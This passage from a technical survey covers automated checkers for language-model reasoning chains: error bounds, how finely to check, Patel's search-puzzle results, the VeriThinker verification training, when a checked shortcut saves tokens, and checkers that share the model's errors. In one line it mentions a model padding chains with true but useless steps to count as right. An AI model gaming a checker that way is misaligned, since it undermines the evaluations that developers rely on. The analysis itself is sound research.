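Real checkers make mistakes, and the theorem allows for them. Let γ be the share of problems on which the models always have at least the chance α of finding a right next step. Let ε_s and ε_c be bounds on the probability of a soundness error and a completeness error while the system works on a problem. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training process:

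- the system returns a wrong chain on at most a share ε_s of problems
- it answers "I don't know" on at most a share (1 − γ) + ε_c + ε_s + δ

With γ = 0.9, ε_c = 0.03, ε_s = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, the system is wrong on at most 1% of problems and gives up on at most 15%.

The bound ε_s is hard to meet because it covers every verdict in a run, including those on retries. Suppose the checker accepts 95% of correct steps and 10% of wrong ones, independently. The model above proposes a correct step 20% of the time, so each proposal has a 19% chance of being correct and accepted (0.2 × 0.95) and an 8% chance of being wrong and accepted (0.8 × 0.1). Only about 70% of accepted steps are then correct, and a ten-step chain is correct only 3% of the time. For 95% of chains to be correct, the checker could accept only about one in 800 wrong steps.

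The theorem also assumes that the set of checkers training can choose from includes a perfect one, and that new problems come from the same distribution as the training problems. During training, an expert or a stock of correct solutions must supply accurate verdicts. A step must be useful as well as true to count as "right", since otherwise a model could fill the chain with true statements that don't help solve the problem. Balcan and colleagues acknowledge that human verdicts may be noisy and that their methods may take too much computation to be practical.

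Training should also include steps that models produce while interacting with the checker. If the checker rejects a correct step, a model may respond with a kind of mistake it never made under a perfect checker. Balcan and colleagues prove that a checker trained only on examples with perfect verdicts can need far more examples to reach the same soundness. An error rate measured on a fixed set of solutions may therefore not hold once the checker is in use.

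### How much each check should cover

A developer can check a chain after every primitive step or less often. Suppose a solution has 20 primitive steps, the model gets each one right 95% of the time, and it must rewrite any block in which a perfect checker finds an error. The table shows the number of steps the model writes, including rewrites, plus the work of checking, measured in primitive steps.

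| Granularity of each check | Steps written | Total if a check costs one step | Total if a check redoes the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 21 | 42 | 42 |
| 5 steps | 26 | 31 | 52 |
| 20 steps | 56 | 59 | 112 |

If checking a block takes the same work whatever its length, blocks of five require the least total work of these options. Larger blocks contain errors more often and take more work to rewrite. If the checker has to redo the block, checking every step requires the least work. Lines that show all their operations, like those in the composed chains of Matsutani and colleagues, help a checker avoid that extra work.

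A line's content can matter as much as the number of steps it covers. Patel (2026), in *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought*, fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Nvidia model on the written steps of programs that solve nine kinds of puzzle. In the hardest kind, symbols replace the digits in a few calculations, the operations are also hidden, and the solver must work out both to answer a new calculation. A search program that tries possibilities and backtracks solved 71% of these puzzles. Patel tried eleven ways of writing out the searches for training, but the trained model solved between 1% and 7%.

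The arithmetic was right on 97% to 100% of the lines Patel audited, but the conclusion followed from the numbers on only 16% to 57%, depending on the type of line. A checker that tested only the arithmetic would have passed one line where the model needed a product ending in 4. The model wrote that 6 × 4 ends in 4, then concluded that nothing matched and ruled out the correct operation. It had learned the phrase "none matches" without learning when to use it.

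Patel calls a conclusion "witnessed" if its line restates the evidence for it. A simple program can check a witnessed conclusion without reading the rest of the chain. Asking the model for witnessed conclusions made its failures easy to find, but didn't make it draw the conclusions correctly.

The difficulty was in searching for the key that links symbols to digits. When Patel gave the model this key, accuracy on the same puzzles rose from 3% to 57%. The winner of the competition that supplied the puzzles instead trained a model to memorise 4,205 candidate patterns for these puzzles and to check candidates in its reasoning. That entry scored 92% over all nine kinds of puzzle, compared with about 85% for Patel's. These overall scores are only indirect evidence about the hardest kind, which made up less than 9% of the test.

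Patel's conclusion that such training can teach models to memorise and verify, but not to search, is probably too broad. Valmeekam and colleagues' small models did learn to write valid maze searches, where the maze shows which moves are possible. In Patel's puzzles, no single line reveals a digit, so the model must track many possibilities that it can't yet confirm or rule out.

### Learning to verify, and writing less

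Training a model to check solutions can also shorten its own reasoning. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue in *VeriThinker* that reasoning models recheck their work so often because they are poor at recognising when it is right. They fine-tuned models on about 340,000 problems with solutions, to reply with one fixed sentence if the solution was correct and another if it wasn't. The solutions contained no rechecking, but training scored only the replies, so it didn't teach the models to copy the solutions.

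The table shows the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The third row is the same model fine-tuned on short solutions.

| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3,791 tokens, 94.0% | 14,321 tokens, 38.7% |
| Learning to verify | 2,125 tokens, 94.8% | 10,287 tokens, 40.8% |
| Short solutions | 2,064 tokens, 91.2% | 9,686 tokens, 32.1% |

The two methods cut similar amounts of text, but only learning to verify preserved accuracy. To find out why, Chen and colleagues took the beginnings of 50 correct solutions and measured how likely each model was to write "Wait" next, a common sign of rechecking. Both trained models were much less likely than the original to write it. When the researchers planted errors, such as 3 × 7 = 27, the model that had learned to verify became about 1 percentage point more likely than the original to write "Wait", while the one trained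 on short solutions remained much less likely.

Training worked about as well with the replies "North" and "South", or with the two verdict sentences swapped, as with the original wording. It failed to shorten the reasoning when the replies were random, so the model had to learn the difference between right and wrong solutions, and practice at giving short replies wasn't enough.

### When a checked shortcut pays

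A system can try a short route first, check the answer, and fall back to the long route if the check fails. This saves tokens on average if

shortcut cost + check cost + P(fallback) × long-route cost < long-route cost

Suppose the shortcut takes 150 tokens, the check 200 and the long route 1,000. The shortcut is right 90% of the time, and the checker accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. In 1,000 problems, this gives:

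| Shortcut's answer | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 855 | 45 |
| Wrong | 10 | 90 |

The checker rejects 135 answers, so the probability of fallback is 0.135. The expected total is 150 + 200 + 0.135 × 1,000 = 485 tokens, less than half as many as the long route uses. Of the 865 accepted answers, 10 are wrong, or about 1.2%.

With these token counts, the system saves tokens if it falls back less than 65% of the time. At the same fallback rate, the check could use up to 715 tokens before the saving disappeared. A checker that repeats the whole derivation would therefore never save tokens.

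The inequality covers only token use. A checker that accepted everything would reduce token use to 350, but 10% of the answers would be wrong. A developer therefore has to set a limit on wrong answers first, then look for the system that meets it with the fewest tokens. The long route must also still work, and a model trained only to give answers may no longer be able to use it.

Chen and colleagues tested a system of this kind on MATH-500. A Qwen model built for mathematics drafted a short solution, and the DeepSeek model, also with 7 billion parameters, checked it after being trained to verify solutions. The DeepSeek model rejected 14.6% of the drafts and solved those problems itself. The system averaged 614 tokens for the draft and 656 for the rest, compared with 3,791 for the original DeepSeek model. It was 93.4% accurate and 4.2 times as fast as the original.

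The DeepSeek model that had learned to verify is a stronger baseline. On its own, it used 2,125 tokens and reached 94.8% accuracy. Compared with that, the drafts saved about 40% of the tokens but lowered accuracy by 1.4 points.

Each fallback took about 4,400 tokens, roughly twice the trained model's average, presumably because the drafts tended to fail on harder problems. The simple calculation doesn't account for this difference, because it assumes that the long route takes the same number of tokens on every problem.

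*FlowPIE* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) includes a proposal to apply the same approach inside a chain of reasoning. Recurring groups of steps would become macro steps, each with an interface that lists its inputs, its output and the properties the output should have. A checker would test only the interface, and the model would write out the long version if the test failed. The proposal is untested. An automatic idea generator wrote it, along with a plan for an experiment, as a sample of its output.

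### When the checker makes the same mistakes

The calculation depends on how often the checker accepts wrong answers, which is easy to underestimate. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests on solutions from the same Qwen model, 94.6% of the solutions the checker accepted were right. This figure is high partly because most of the solutions were right. Together with the other reported rates, it implies that the checker accepted about a third of the wrong solutions.

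The rate can be worse if the model and the checker tend to make the same mistakes, which may happen if they learned from similar data. Suppose a checker accepts 10% of random arithmetic slips in a developer's tests, but 60% of the errors that the model actually makes. Then 60 of the 100 wrong answers get through, and the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 1.2% to about 6.6%. Expected token use falls from 485 to 435 because the checker sends fewer answers back, so a developer who tracked only token use would think the system had improved.

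If the model keeps proposing the same wrong step, each retry gives the checker another chance to accept it. Having several similar checkers vote doesn't help much if they are all likely to be wrong about the same step. Developers can estimate the checker's error rate more realistically by testing it on the model's own mistakes. They can also use a check that works differently from the original reasoning, such as using division to check a multiplication.

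Even a proof assistant can't detect a misreading of the question if the formal statement contains the same misreading. For example, a robe that takes two bolts of blue fibre and half that much white needs 3 bolts in all. If a model takes "half that much" to mean half a bolt and writes the Lean statement itself, the kernel will confirm that 2 + ½ = 2½.
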